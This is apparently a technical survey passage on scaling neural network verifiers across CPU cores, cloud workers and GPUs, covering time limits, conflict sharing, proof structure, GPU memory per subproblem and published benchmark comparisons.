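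The loss depends on how much of their limit the successful calls use. Let this fraction be q, and suppose that every call times out until a certain level, where every call succeeds. Each level has N times as many calls as the one above, with limits F times as long, so the ratio of lost time to useful time is below

1/(q(NF − 1)).

With N = 4 and F = 1.5, this is 1/(5q). Lost time is at most a fifth of useful time if successful calls use their whole limit, but can be ten times useful time if they use only 2% of it.

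Longer limits waste fewer calls but give the verifier fewer chances to split a hard subproblem. With no limit at all, no work is lost, but one hard subproblem can delay the whole search. With very short limits, the number of subproblems grows quickly. Wu and colleagues suggest that this growth may explain why Neurify, a verifier that splits eagerly, solved some queries very fast but hardly any after 1,500 seconds.

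Splitting can add work even when no call times out, because a child may be as hard as its parent. If a query and both of its children each take 100 seconds, two workers solving the children finish no sooner than one worker solving the original query. This can happen when the split neuron has little effect on the property. The proof is then nearly the same for both of the neuron's states, so the two workers build nearly the same tree.

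A worker can avoid some of this repetition by handing over part of its search instead of abandoning it. In work stealing, an idle worker takes an open subproblem from a busy one, which continues with the rest. Gent and colleagues also describe a method in which a timed-out worker passes on constraints that exclude everything it has already searched. Later workers still rebuild the solver's internal state, but they do not search the excluded region.

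### Conflicts between neuron states

Two workers with nearly identical trees could avoid the duplication by exchanging conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that no counterexample can have. Suppose one worker searches the half where neuron d is active, and another searches the half where d is inactive. The first worker closes a subproblem in which neurons a and b are also active, and the proof does not depend on the state of d. No counterexample can then have both a and b active, so the second worker can skip every subproblem with that combination. If the proof did depend on d, the conflict would have to include d's active state, and the second worker could not use it.

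Conflicts can also combine to settle larger parts of the search. *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons. One conflict showed that neuron a could not be active, and a later one showed that b could not be active while a was inactive, so both had to be inactive. With b inactive, c had to be inactive too, but another conflict ruled out a and c both being inactive. No combination was left, which proved the property. The search took 17 subproblems, compared with 179 for Marabou.

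BICCOS writes the same kind of fact as linear inequalities, called cuts. With either form, the verifier has to find out which neuron states a proof needs. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gets this information from the proof. When a linear program has no solution, a weighted sum of its constraints gives a contradiction. PICID finds the bounds in that sum, traces them back to the splits that produced them, and leaves the other splits out of the conflict.

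Whether workers can share a conflict depends on how the verifier split the query. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, prove that a conflict remains valid when the input region shrinks. After an input split, both halves can therefore inherit the parent's conflicts. But a conflict learned in one half may be wrong in the other, so workers on different halves cannot simply exchange conflicts. Workers can exchange them after a neuron split, because the split fixes a neuron's state and the conflict can include that state.

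Elsaleh and colleagues also measured the time saved by reusing conflicts from timed-out calls, on 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller that Marabou could not solve in the first five seconds. When a call timed out, Marabou split the input region in half and multiplied the time limit by 1.5. Keeping the parent call's conflicts reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92.

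Marabou achieved this gain with very few conflicts. It recorded an average of 7.9, and these closed a subproblem or fixed a neuron only 1.7 times. The result is possible because fixing a single neuron near the root can halve the tree. However, the paper also describes a way to avoid encoding the network again for every query, and if only the version with conflicts used it, part of the speedup comes from that.

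### Why workers do not share everything

A conflict learned by one worker helps another only if it arrives before the other worker has finished the subproblems that the conflict would close. A GPU processes the subproblems in a batch together, so none of them can use a conflict learned from another in the same batch.

Finding short conflicts also takes time. *DeepCDCL* tests which splits are necessary by solving a series of linear programs, and this was so slow that Liu and colleagues moved it to separate threads. Ten threads search while ten others shorten conflicts and add them to a common pool. Each search thread checks the pool before its next step. The threads that shorten conflicts process only the latest closed subproblems so that they can keep up.

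With 20 threads for each verifier, *DeepCDCL* proved four more true properties than Marabou on the MNIST networks but found counterexamples for six fewer false ones. Liu and colleagues explain that Marabou's threads cover a broader part of the search space, while *DeepCDCL* can keep searching a region without counterexamples until it has ruled them out. The experiment compares whole verifiers, so it does not show how much each thread benefited from conflicts found by the others.

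The number of messages each worker receives grows with the number of workers. If 1,000 workers each learn ten conflicts per second and share them all, every worker receives 9,990 per second and has to check them against its own subproblems. Many of these would be useless, because verifiers learn facts that the final proof does not need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing such facts afterwards.

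This problem is older in SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula has a solution and learn far more conflicts, called clauses. Gent and colleagues report that the first version of ManySAT shared only clauses with at most eight literals, and that the 2010 version of Plingeling shared only clauses that fix a single variable. In a comparison with four threads, Plingeling performed best overall because its sequential solver was stronger, although its speedup over that solver was only 1.60, the lowest of the group.

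### The structure of SAT proofs

*Resolution and Parallelizability* (Katsirelos, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2013) studies how much faster SAT solvers could become if sharing clauses took no time and every worker knew at once which ones were useful. It examines proofs that a formula has no solution, which correspond to proofs in verification that a property holds.

A SAT solver derives each learned clause from the original formula and from clauses it learned earlier. Katsirelos and colleagues assign depth 0 to the original clauses and give each learned clause a depth one greater than that of the deepest clause used to derive it. The proof ends with the empty clause, a contradiction. The limit W/D applies here too, with clauses in place of subproblems. If a proof has 10,000 learned clauses and depth 100, then even with unlimited workers, deriving it can be at most 100 times as fast as with one.

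Researchers recorded proofs from a solver called Glucose and counted the clauses at each depth. One proof, from hardware verification, was several hundred levels deep, and many of those levels had only one clause. At each of these levels, every deeper clause depended on that one, directly or indirectly, so all workers would have had to wait for it.

Proof depth alone predicted real speedups poorly. Katsirelos and colleagues compared Glucose with a parallel version that ran on eight processors and shared about 5% of its learned clauses. On 154 formulas, the correlation between depth and measured speedup was 0.25, or 0.35 without one outlier. Depth often allowed speedups in the hundreds or thousands, far more than eight processors could give.

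Their second measure, the makespan, depends on the number of workers. Each clause is assigned to a time step, with at most k clauses per step for k workers and each clause later than the ones it depends on. The makespan is the smallest possible number of steps. For example, suppose a proof has four clauses that follow from the formula, a fifth that needs all four, four more that need the fifth, and a final contradiction that needs those four. One worker takes ten steps, two workers take six and four workers take four. More workers would not reduce the number of steps, so the speedup cannot exceed 2.5.

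Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, so Katsirelos and colleagues used a greedy one, which has the factor-of-two guarantee from the first section. On a proof of roughly 100,000 clauses from a planning puzzle, the speedup was almost proportional to the number of workers up to about 64 workers, and hardly increased beyond 1,024. Across the 154 proofs, efficiency dropped sharply beyond 128 workers. For one proof from cryptography, the speedup could not exceed 100 times, and reaching that limit took more than 1,024 workers.

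These are best cases, because the schedule is built from the whole proof, passes clauses on immediately and includes no useless ones. So even sharing everything would not keep thousands of workers busy on such proofs. Katsirelos and colleagues suggest changing the solvers to look for proofs that are easier to divide, even if this makes a single worker slower.

The speedup predicted by the schedule for 1,024 workers had a correlation of 0.51 with the measured speedup on eight workers. This is a stronger correlation than depth had, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Proof structure also cannot fully explain the poor results of parallel SAT solvers at the time. The best solvers in a 2011 competition were only about three times as fast on 32 cores, while even the cryptographic proof allowed a 100-fold speedup.

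### Whether network verifiers face the same limit

Gent and colleagues doubt that the result applies when workers search separate parts of a problem, since each worker then builds its own proof. They describe a large example from mathematics, in which a solver divided the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem into many parts and solved each one independently. It used 35,000 hours of processor time on 800 cores and finished in about two days, so the cores were busy roughly 90% of the time. There is no single-worker time for comparison, but the solver clearly had enough independent work. Wu and colleagues' splitting method follows the same approach.

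Proofs from network verifiers also have a different shape. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) represents them as trees in which each leaf has its own proof that no counterexample exists there. That proof may use facts learned at the nodes above the leaf but doesn't depend on other branches, so workers could prove most of the tree in parallel if it were known in advance. The long chains of dependent steps in verification come mainly from finding the tree.

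When workers use conflicts from other branches, the proof becomes more like a SAT proof. In the example from *DeepCDCL*, conflicts reduced the search from 179 subproblems to 17, about the same factor as the speedup from ten perfectly efficient workers. But several of the remaining steps depended on earlier conflicts, and 17 subproblems would leave most of a large machine idle. Sharing conflicts can therefore reduce both the running time and the parallel speedup.

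How far this matters depends on how many conflicts verifiers learn and use. In the other experiments by Elsaleh and colleagues, Marabou recorded more conflicts than on the docking queries but still used few of them:

| Task | Conflicts recorded | Times they closed a subproblem or fixed a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Docking controller, input splitting | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Largest safe perturbation, MNIST | 107.4 | 8.2 |
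| Smallest set of decisive pixels, traffic signs | 92.1 | 2.3 |

All figures are averages per task. The last row covers only the 70 of 1,000 images on which Marabou learned reusable conflicts. These numbers are tiny compared with the 100,000 clauses in the planning proof, and with so few links between branches, the bottlenecks that Katsirelos and colleagues found are unlikely to matter much. However, Marabou recorded every split on the path to a closed subproblem, including unnecessary ones. Leaving those out would give shorter conflicts, which would apply more often and create more dependencies.

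No one seems to have published a measurement of the depth or makespan of a network verifier's proofs. PICID already traces which earlier facts each proof uses, so its records could provide the dependencies needed to build a schedule for the proof steps. Comparing the makespan with and without shared conflicts would show whether sharing saves more time by reducing work than it loses by reducing parallelism.

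## GPU memory and the size of a batch

A 32-core machine has 32 workers for any network, but on a GPU each worker is one slot in a batch, so the number of workers depends on how much memory each subproblem takes, which varies with the network. The main example here is α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, as its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*.

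### One pass for many subproblems

Zhou and colleagues give pseudocode for the search's main loop. In each round, the verifier takes n open subproblems, splits each one, and bounds all 2n children in one pass. Hard queries take a few hundred rounds.

The verifier carries a bound back through a layer of 256 neurons by multiplying a row of 256 coefficients by the layer's 256 × 256 weight matrix. All subproblems use the same weights, so it can stack the rows of B subproblems into one matrix and multiply it by the weights in a single operation. The slopes differ between subproblems, but they only rescale individual coefficients, and the GPU can rescale all the rows at once.

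The time for such a layer step has a fixed part, for starting the operation and reading the weights from memory, and a part that grows with B. For a rough estimate, suppose a GPU takes 10 microseconds (μs) to start an operation, reads 0.7 trillion bytes per second and performs 35 trillion additions or multiplications per second. With 256 neurons per layer, the fixed part is about 10.4 μs and each row adds 0.0037 μs. With 4,096 neurons, the fixed part is 106 μs and each row adds 0.96 μs.

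| Rows in the batch | Time, 256 neurons | Share of peak arithmetic | Time, 4,096 neurons | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 μs | 0.04% | 107 μs | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10.7 μs | 3% | 202 μs | 48% |
| 1,000 | 14.1 μs | 27% | 1,065 μs | 90% |
| 10,000 | 47.8 μs | 78% | 9,693 μs | 99% |
| 100,000 | 385 μs | 97% | 95,976 μs | over 99% |

On the narrow network, bounding 100 subproblems takes hardly longer than bounding one. But increasing the batch from 10,000 to 100,000 makes the step take eight times as long, so throughput rises only slightly. Batching can raise throughput to at most about 2,800 times that of bounding one subproblem at a time on the narrow network, and 110 times on the wide one. These estimates are optimistic because they leave out the time to read and write the subproblems' own coefficients.

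A batch can also be too small to use the GPU fully. The default batch size is 64 in MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation for a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN. By the same estimate, a batch of 64 would use about 2% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity on the narrow network. α,β-CROWN can enlarge its batch automatically when it runs on a single GPU.

### What the GPU has to store

The GPU stores the network's weights once, however many subproblems are in the batch. It also stores the cuts in BICCOS once. Zhou and colleagues extended the bounding method so that subproblems with different fixed neurons can all use the same set of cuts, because adapting the cuts to each subproblem would take too much computation.

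Each subproblem adds data of its own:

- the lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input,
- the coefficient matrices that the verifier carries back through the layers,
- the relaxation slopes α, and the multipliers β for the splits.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the slopes' dimensions as layers × output specifications × batch × neurons. An output specification is one quantity that the verifier bounds, such as the correct digit's score minus another digit's score. A ten-class classifier has nine of these. With six layers of 256 neurons and one specification, a subproblem has 1,536 slopes, which take about 6 KB at four bytes each.

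Tuning the slopes takes more memory, because the verifier needs a gradient for each one. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library by default also uses the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages per slope, and saves the slopes that have given the best bound so far. Counting the slope itself, the verifier stores five numbers per slope.

The number of specifications matters even more. If the verifier also tunes the bounds of hidden neurons, each of these neurons becomes a specification with its own slopes for all earlier layers. In a network with six layers of n neurons, this adds (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) · n² = 15n² slopes for the lower bounds alone.

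| Slopes for one subproblem, one number each | 256 neurons per layer | 4,096 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Output only, one specification | 6 KB | 98 KB |
| Output and hidden layers, slopes shared within a layer | 22 KB | 344 KB |
| Output and hidden layers, separate slopes | 3.9 MB | 1.0 GB |

By default, auto_LiRPA tunes only the last layer's bounds. It also has an option that makes all neurons in a hidden layer share one set of slopes, which gives slightly looser bounds.

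Memory use therefore depends little on the size of the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of branch-and-bound on a small transformer with 0.3 MB of weights. Memory use peaked at 1,020 MB, although the search covered only 78 subproblems. On a large residual network for CIFAR-100, the weights took about 95 MB and the slopes took more than 4 GB, even though α,β-CROWN proved the property at the root.

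### Memory per subproblem

To measure how memory grows with the batch, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used a 256×6 network for MNIST. They ran exactly ten rounds at each of two batch sizes:

| Batch size | Subproblems in ten rounds | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 211.7 MB |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537.3 MB |

The second batch has 3,584 more slots than the first and uses 1,325.6 MB more memory, or 0.37 MB per additional slot. Subtracting 512 × 0.37 MB from the first batch's peak memory leaves about 22 MB that does not depend on batch size. A 48 GB card, the size used in the tests, could therefore hold about 130,000 subproblems of this network. This estimate extrapolates to a batch 32 times as large as any tested and assumes that memory use keeps growing linearly.

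The network has 1,536 neurons, so each subproblem takes about 240 bytes per neuron. If this stays the same for larger networks, the number of slots falls in proportion to the number of neurons:

| Neurons | Memory per subproblem | Subproblems on a 48 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.37 MB | 130,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 MB | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 24 MB | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 240 MB | 200 |

The figures exclude the weights and assume a constant number of specifications. They would fall much faster if the verifier tuned hidden layers with separate slopes, because doubling the width would then quadruple the memory.

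It is less clear what fills the 240 bytes, which can hold about 60 numbers per neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute almost all of the 1.5 GB in the larger run to slopes. This is plausible if every subproblem had nine specifications, because each neuron would then have nine slopes, and storing five numbers for each slope would take up 45 of the 60. With only one specification, the slopes would take up 5 of the 60. Most of the memory would then hold something else, such as intermediate results that the verifier keeps for computing gradients, and storing fewer slopes would save little.

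A smaller batch is also not necessarily slower. With six layers of 4,096 neurons, a subproblem takes 5.9 MB by the same rule, so about 8,100 fit on the card. According to the timing estimate, 1,000 subproblems use 90% of the card's arithmetic capacity. If the verifier tunes hidden layers, even a single subproblem supplies thousands of rows. On a card this large, the arithmetic units are therefore likely to be busy before the memory is full, except on networks with many narrow layers.

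If one subproblem fits in GPU memory, the verifier can always work through a large queue in small batches. Memory is a harder limit when a single subproblem does not fit. In a network with six layers of 16,384 neurons, separate slopes for all hidden neurons would take 16 GB for one subproblem, or 80 GB with the gradients and the other tuning data.

### Dividing a network between two GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from large-model training that divide a network among GPUs so that none has to hold all of it. Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the weights. Each GPU stores a share of every weight matrix, collects the missing shares just before it processes a layer, and deletes them afterwards. Sharding doesn't change the arithmetic, and in all tests the bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU.

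Tensor parallelism divides the computation itself. It groups the layers in pairs, and each of two GPUs computes half of the neurons between the two layers of a pair. The GPUs then add their results. Each GPU needs only half of the weights and half of the coefficient matrices.

| Network and task | Divided between GPUs | Peak on one GPU | Peak on each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, bounds only | computation | 26,826 MB | 13,513 MB |
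| 4 layers of 4,096, bounds only | weights | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB |
| 4 layers of 8,192, bounds only | weights | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB |
| 8 layers of 4,096, bounds only | weights | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB |
| 256×6 MNIST network, branch-and-bound | weights | 1,537.3 MB | 1,541.4 MB |
| Medium CIFAR-100 residual network, branch-and-bound | weights | 960 MB | 930 MB |
| Large CIFAR-100 residual network, root only | weights | 4,610.6 MB | 4,641.5 MB |

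Dividing the weights cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on the wide networks, but most of this saving cannot come from the weights themselves. Four layers of 4,096 neurons have at most 270 MB of weights at four bytes each, so storing half of them elsewhere saves at most 135 MB, while the measured saving was 1,273 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that on one GPU, auto_LiRPA also allocates large auxiliary buffers when it builds its representation of the network, and that the divided version avoids some of this allocation. A single-GPU version without these buffers might save nearly as much memory.

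Their own formula predicts smaller savings. With d layers of width h and C coefficient matrices in memory at a time, one GPU stores about (d + C) · h² numbers. If P GPUs divide the weights, each stores

h² · (d/P + 1 + C),

where the 1 stands for the layer that it has just assembled. For four layers, two GPUs and C between 1 and 4, the saving is 12.5 to 20%. More GPUs would help less and less, because each still holds all C coefficient matrices. With C = 4, the saving could never exceed 37.5%.

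In branch-and-bound on the MNIST network, dividing the weights saved no memory, because the weights took up only about 1.5 MB and the exchange between the GPUs added 4 MB. Early runs wrongly showed a 27-fold advantage for the divided version because the single GPU enlarged its batch automatically while the divided version kept a fixed batch. Vorobyov and Ilyushin then added a setting that makes both versions process the same subproblems in each round.

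Tensor parallelism almost exactly halved memory use, but it can loosen the bounds. Using CROWN to compute the input ranges of the neurons inside a pair would require the GPUs to communicate at every step, so the implementation uses interval arithmetic instead. Interval arithmetic is exact in the first pair, where the neurons receive linear functions of the input. In later pairs, however, it misses cancellations like the one in the two-neuron example from the first section.

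On the MNIST network with one pair of layers, the bounds changed by less than a millionth. With two pairs, the lower bound dropped by up to 5.64, and with three pairs by up to 792. The bounds remained valid, but a verifier can't prove a margin of a few units with a bound that is hundreds of units too low. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say more communication could recover most of the lost tightness, but they didn't consider it worth the programming effort.

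The halved memory and the loosened bounds come from tests on different networks. The memory test used a network with one hidden layer, where the problem with later pairs does not arise, so the results do not show how much memory the method saves on a deep network.

All the experiments used two GPUs. The results cover memory and bounds but not running times, so they do not show whether either method would make a search faster.

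Vorobyov and Ilyushin rejected a third method, which gives each GPU a consecutive group of layers. They argued that the GPUs would have to send each other full weight matrices at every step. But a GPU could instead pass on the coefficients it has computed, and the GPUs could work on different batches at the same time. No one has tested whether this would be efficient.

### Where open subproblems wait

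If some open subproblems do not fit in the current batch, a verifier can keep them in the computer's main memory, which is often larger than the GPU's. Zhou and colleagues used a server with 480 GB of main memory and a GPU with 96 GB.

A waiting subproblem takes less space than one in a batch, since it needs no gradients or coefficient matrices. If the verifier stores two range limits and one slope per neuron, each waiting subproblem takes 18 KB on the 256×6 network, so 480 GB would hold 26 million. For a network with 100,000 neurons, the same 480 GB would hold 400,000.

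Moving subproblems between the two memories takes about 11 milliseconds per round if the connection carries 25 GB per second and each round loads 5,000 parents and writes back 10,000 children. If the verifier tunes each child for 50 gradient steps, the default that MathWorks lists, the bounding takes about 29 milliseconds by the earlier estimate. If it uses a single pass without tuning, the bounding takes only 0.3 milliseconds, and the GPU spends nearly all its time waiting for data. Loading the next batch while the GPU bounds the current one would hide most of the transfer delay with tuning, but not without it.

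The search order determines how long the queue becomes. A balanced tree with 23 levels has 8.4 million subproblems, half of them on the last level. Breadth-first search has to store the whole last level at once, which takes 77 GB at 18 KB per subproblem. Depth-first search continues with the deepest open subproblems and leaves at most about one batch of siblings waiting on each level. With batches of 5,000, the queue holds about 115,000 subproblems, or 2.1 GB.

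Best-first search often needs nearly as much memory as breadth-first search. If it always takes the subproblems with the lowest bounds, it tends to process the upper levels of the tree first, because bounds usually rise from parent to child. When the search order doesn't change the tree, the extra memory can help only if the property is false.

Zhou and colleagues say that search order does not affect β-CROWN's running time, and that depth-first search has a slight advantage in memory access. One likely reason is that the newest children are still in fast memory. BICCOS still searches breadth-first because this produces shorter cuts, although it also makes the queue longer.

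A verifier can shorten the records instead. If all subproblems reuse the root's neuron ranges, each record needs only the list of splits on its path, which takes less than 100 bytes on a 23-level tree. Even breadth-first search would then need only about 400 MB for its queue. However, the verifier could no longer start from the parent's tuned slopes, so it would probably need more gradient steps for each child.

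### Storing fewer slopes

Stable neurons need no slopes, so if a tenth of the neurons are unstable, a format that skips the stable ones stores a tenth of the slopes. α,β-CROWN has one sparse format for slopes and another for intermediate bounds, and MathWorks lists both as on by default.

Sharing slopes within a layer saves more memory when the verifier tunes hidden layers, but it loosens the bounds, which can make the tree larger. Suppose sharing doubles the number of slots in a batch but adds one level to every path of a balanced tree. The verifier then has twice as many subproblems to bound, so it gains no speed, and it takes twice as long if the GPU was already busy. Sharing is most useful when a subproblem would not fit in memory otherwise, though memory may not be the only reason to choose it. For the small ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN's developers supply settings, reproduced by MathWorks,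 that combine shared slopes with a batch size of 1,000.

Classifiers with many classes pose a similar problem at the root, where each wrong class adds a specification. α,β-CROWN can process these specifications in groups. MATLAB's default limit is 32 classes at a time, and MathWorks notes that GPU memory constrains this number.

### Lower precision

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory they take, but rounding can make a proof wrong. Between 2,048 and 4,096, the standard 16-bit format can represent only even numbers. Suppose a lower bound is 2,048 − 2,049 + 0.5 = −0.5. In 16 bits, 2,049 rounds to 2,048, so the bound becomes +0.5 and the verifier would close a subproblem that may contain a counterexample. The same error can occur in 32 bits, but only with numbers above 16 million or with much smaller margins.

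A verifier can keep its proof valid despite rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, including all intermediate results. This loosens the bounds, and the effect adds up over many layers. Alternatively, the verifier can search in low precision and recheck each closed subproblem in higher precision.

Rounding the slopes is a safer way to save memory. A rounded slope remains valid if it stays between 0 and 1 and the verifier computes the final bound from the rounded value with sufficient precision. Errors in the gradients and running averages don't invalidate the proof either, since they only affect which slopes the tuning finds. If slopes and their tuning data make up 45 of the 60 numbers stored per neuron, storing those 45 in 16 bits each would reduce memory by 37.5% and allow 1.6 times as many slots.

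### Giving each GPU its own part of the tree

Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs. The simplest way is along the batch dimension, so each GPU holds all the slopes for some of the subproblems. This amounts to giving each GPU its own part of the search tree, which they list as a separate goal for making verification faster.

Each GPU then needs a full copy of the weights, which takes 1.5 MB for the 256×6 network and about 126 MB for the largest networks in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, which have 31.6 million parameters. Two 48 GB cards would have about 260,000 slots for the MNIST network and would use the same bounding method as one card. The GPUs would communicate only to exchange subproblems or cuts. But the second card helps only if the tree has enough open subproblems for both.

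If a network is too large for one GPU, a group of GPUs can divide its weights and work on one part of the tree while other groups work on the rest. The GPUs in a group must then exchange weights during every gradient step, which adds time. With two GPUs per group, 95 MB of weights and a connection of 25 GB per second, collecting the missing half takes about 1.9 milliseconds. Doing this twice in each of 50 gradient steps, once for the bound and once for the gradient, adds 190 milliseconds per round. This time is the same for one subproblem as for thousands, so a group needs a large batch to keep the added time per subproblem small.

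## Measured scaling of verifiers on cores, cloud workers and GPUs

Published experiments on parallel verifiers often change the splitting method, the time limits or the whole algorithm along with the number of workers. The measured speedups therefore mean little unless the reader knows the hardware, the queries and how the queries were chosen.

### Five queries on up to a thousand cloud workers

In 2020, Wu and colleagues ran Marabou on 4 to 1,000 workers on Amazon's Lambda cloud service. They used gg, a platform that represents a computation as a graph of tasks. Each task was one time-limited call to Marabou.

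The experiment used five of the hardest true ACAS Xu properties that Marabou could prove in under two hours on four cores. It ran each query three times and took the median time, because network delays vary. The curve shows the mean time over the five queries.

The mean time falls steadily as the number of workers grows to more than a hundred, and flattens only when the runs take a few minutes. With 4 to 16 workers, threads on one machine took about as long as the cloud workers, so sending subproblems over the network added little time. This is plausible because the time limits start at five seconds, far longer than it takes to send a small file.

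The time can fall steadily as workers are added even if they are not fully efficient. Wu and colleagues describe the slope of the curve but do not list speedups. If each doubling of the workers cut the time by 43% instead of 50%, the curve would still be a straight line on logarithmic axes, but going from 4 to 128 workers would make the search only about 16 times as fast instead of 32.

The selection rule also affects where the curve flattens. A query solved within two hours on four cores needs at most 28,800 core-seconds of work. Divided perfectly among workers, that work would take 288 seconds on 100 workers and 29 seconds on 1,000. The time limit grows by half after each time-out, so a path with six time-outs in a row takes at least 104 seconds, however many workers there are. A query with far more work might keep a thousand workers busy, but the two-hour rule excluded such queries.

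The same rule favoured queries that split well, since Marabou had already solved all of them by splitting. The experiment also used input splitting, which suits these networks.

One setting changed along with the number of workers. When a call timed out, Marabou split its subproblem into

N = 2^⌊(5 + log₂ P)/3⌋

parts. This gives 4 parts with 4 workers, 8 with 16 workers and 16 with 1,000. With more parts, fewer calls time out. Suppose that successful calls use half their time limit. By the formula for lost time in the section on uneven subproblems, time-outs then add up to 40% to the useful work when N is 4, but only 9% when N is 16. If the useful work stayed the same, this change alone could make the largest runs about 1.3 times as fast. Finer splits can also add useful work, however, so the net effect could go either way.

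### One core against eight

Wu and colleagues also compared one core with eight on 680 queries, limiting each query to one hour. The queries covered ACAS Xu, digit classifiers trained on MNIST, and the TinyTaxiNet networks, which estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The one-core runs had 8 GB of memory and the eight-core runs had 64 GB.

| Queries solved | One core | Eight cores, input splitting | Eight cores, neuron splitting | Eight cores, best configuration |
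|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, true | 101 | 130 | 125 | 131 |
| ACAS Xu, false | 40 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| TinyTaxiNet, true | 141 | 110 | 147 | 149 |
| TinyTaxiNet, false | 34 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| MNIST, true | 140 | 78 | 181 | 185 |
| MNIST, false | 11 | 19 | 22 | 29 |
| All 680 queries | 467 | 416 | 554 | 574 |

The best configuration used eight cores and solved 23% more queries than one core. It split inputs on ACAS Xu and neurons on the image networks, fixed some neurons before the search, and used a rule to choose which state of a neuron to try first. Neuron splitting alone, also on eight cores, solved 19% more queries than one core, so most of the gain came from splitting the search across cores.

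With input splitting, eight cores solved fewer queries than one core. The drop was largest on true MNIST properties, where eight cores proved 78 and one core proved 140. Each image has 784 inputs, so halving the range of one input leaves each part of the query about as hard as the original.

The time limits make this much worse. Consider the MNIST network with 200 neurons, and suppose that input splits do not make the query easier. Wu and colleagues set the first time limit in seconds to 10% of the network's size, which is 20 seconds here if size means the number of neurons. Marabou starts with eight subproblems, one per core. If they all time out, it creates 32 with a limit of 30 seconds, then 128 with a limit of 45 seconds. These three rounds take 20, 120 and 720 seconds. The next round has 512 subproblems, and if each needs more than 45 seconds, the search cannot finish within the hour.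 Eight cores could therefore prove only properties that one core proves in 45 seconds, even though one core working on the undivided query could run for the full 3,600 seconds.

Input splitting did help with false MNIST properties, raising the number solved from 11 to 19, because the search can stop at the first counterexample.

The running times on TinyTaxiNet show a similar difference between true and false properties. One core solved 34 false properties in a total of 4,591 seconds, and eight cores with neuron splitting solved 34 in 433 seconds. If these were the same queries, the speedup was 10.6, more than the number of cores. With input splitting, the speedup was 2.5.

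For true properties, the totals are much less informative. One core proved 141 in 33,909 seconds, and eight cores with neuron splitting proved 147 in 23,079 seconds. The six extra proofs may have taken from a few seconds to an hour each. If the eight-core runs also proved the first 141, their speedup on those was between 1.5 and 23.

### Many queries on one machine

A user with hundreds of queries can also run a separate query on each core. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, points out that this may be more efficient than running the queries one at a time, each on all the cores.

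In the results from Wu and colleagues, the one-core runs took 179,889 seconds for the 467 solved queries. If each of the other 213 used its full hour, an eight-core machine running eight queries at a time would finish all 680 in about 33 hours. The best eight-core configuration solved 23% more queries, but it runs one query at a time and would need about 154 hours, 4.7 times as much machine time.

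With 154 hours on the same machine, the one-core version could instead spend about five and a half hours on each query that it failed to solve within one hour. Nobody knows how many it would then solve. The estimate assumes that eight simultaneous searches do not slow each other down by competing for memory access.

Different verifiers can also share the cores. König tested this on 2,500 robustness queries about networks trained on CIFAR-10. With 3,600 seconds on one core, Neurify solved 915 and VeriNet solved 841. Giving each of them 1,800 seconds solved 963. With perfect speedup on two cores, Neurify would solve the same 915 in 1,800 seconds, so running two different verifiers solved more queries than doubling the speed of one would.

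Marabou 2.0 has a milder form of this approach, a portfolio mode in which every worker solves the whole query with a different random seed (Wu et al., 2024). The random steps influence which neuron the search splits next, so this mode could save time on true properties as well as false ones. But each worker still has to complete a whole proof, so the running time can only fall to that of the fastest worker.

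### From linear programs to GPU bounds

*Fast and Complete* (2020) reports that branch-and-bound on a single GPU was about ten times as fast as verifiers that solve linear programs for their subproblems. This speedup is small for a processor with thousands of arithmetic units, and it does not isolate the effect of the hardware, because the GPU version also replaces the linear programs with bound propagation, which can give weaker bounds. Bound propagation can also fail to detect contradictory split conditions, which would make the search incomplete, so the method still solves a few linear programs.

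Measuring how much the GPU contributes would require running the same bound propagation on a CPU. Comparisons between separately developed verifiers do not do this, and the verifiers also differ in which networks they can read.

König ran five CPU verifiers and three GPU verifiers on 79 networks. Each CPU verifier had one Intel Xeon core and 3 GB of memory, and each GPU verifier had an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti. Every verifier had one hour per query. The best results on ReLU networks were as follows.

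| Dataset | Queries | Best CPU verifier | Best GPU verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | VeriNet, 1,799 | α,β-CROWN, 2,247 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | Neurify, 915 | BaDNB, 2,332 |

The gap on CIFAR-10 is mostly due to limited software support. Every CPU verifier returned errors on at least 1,400 of the queries, largely because it could not process the network's structure. A faster CPU would not have prevented these errors. Neurify solved 83% of the queries on which it did not return such an error.

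König also adjusted the comparison for cost. At Amazon's prices, a GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour as a small CPU machine, so he cut the GPU verifiers' time limit by that factor, from an hour to about 77 seconds. They were still often the cheapest way to solve a query. Over a range of perturbation sizes, however, Marabou solved the most MNIST queries that no other verifier could solve within the same budget. König calls this comparison illustrative because its result depends on the chosen machines and prices.

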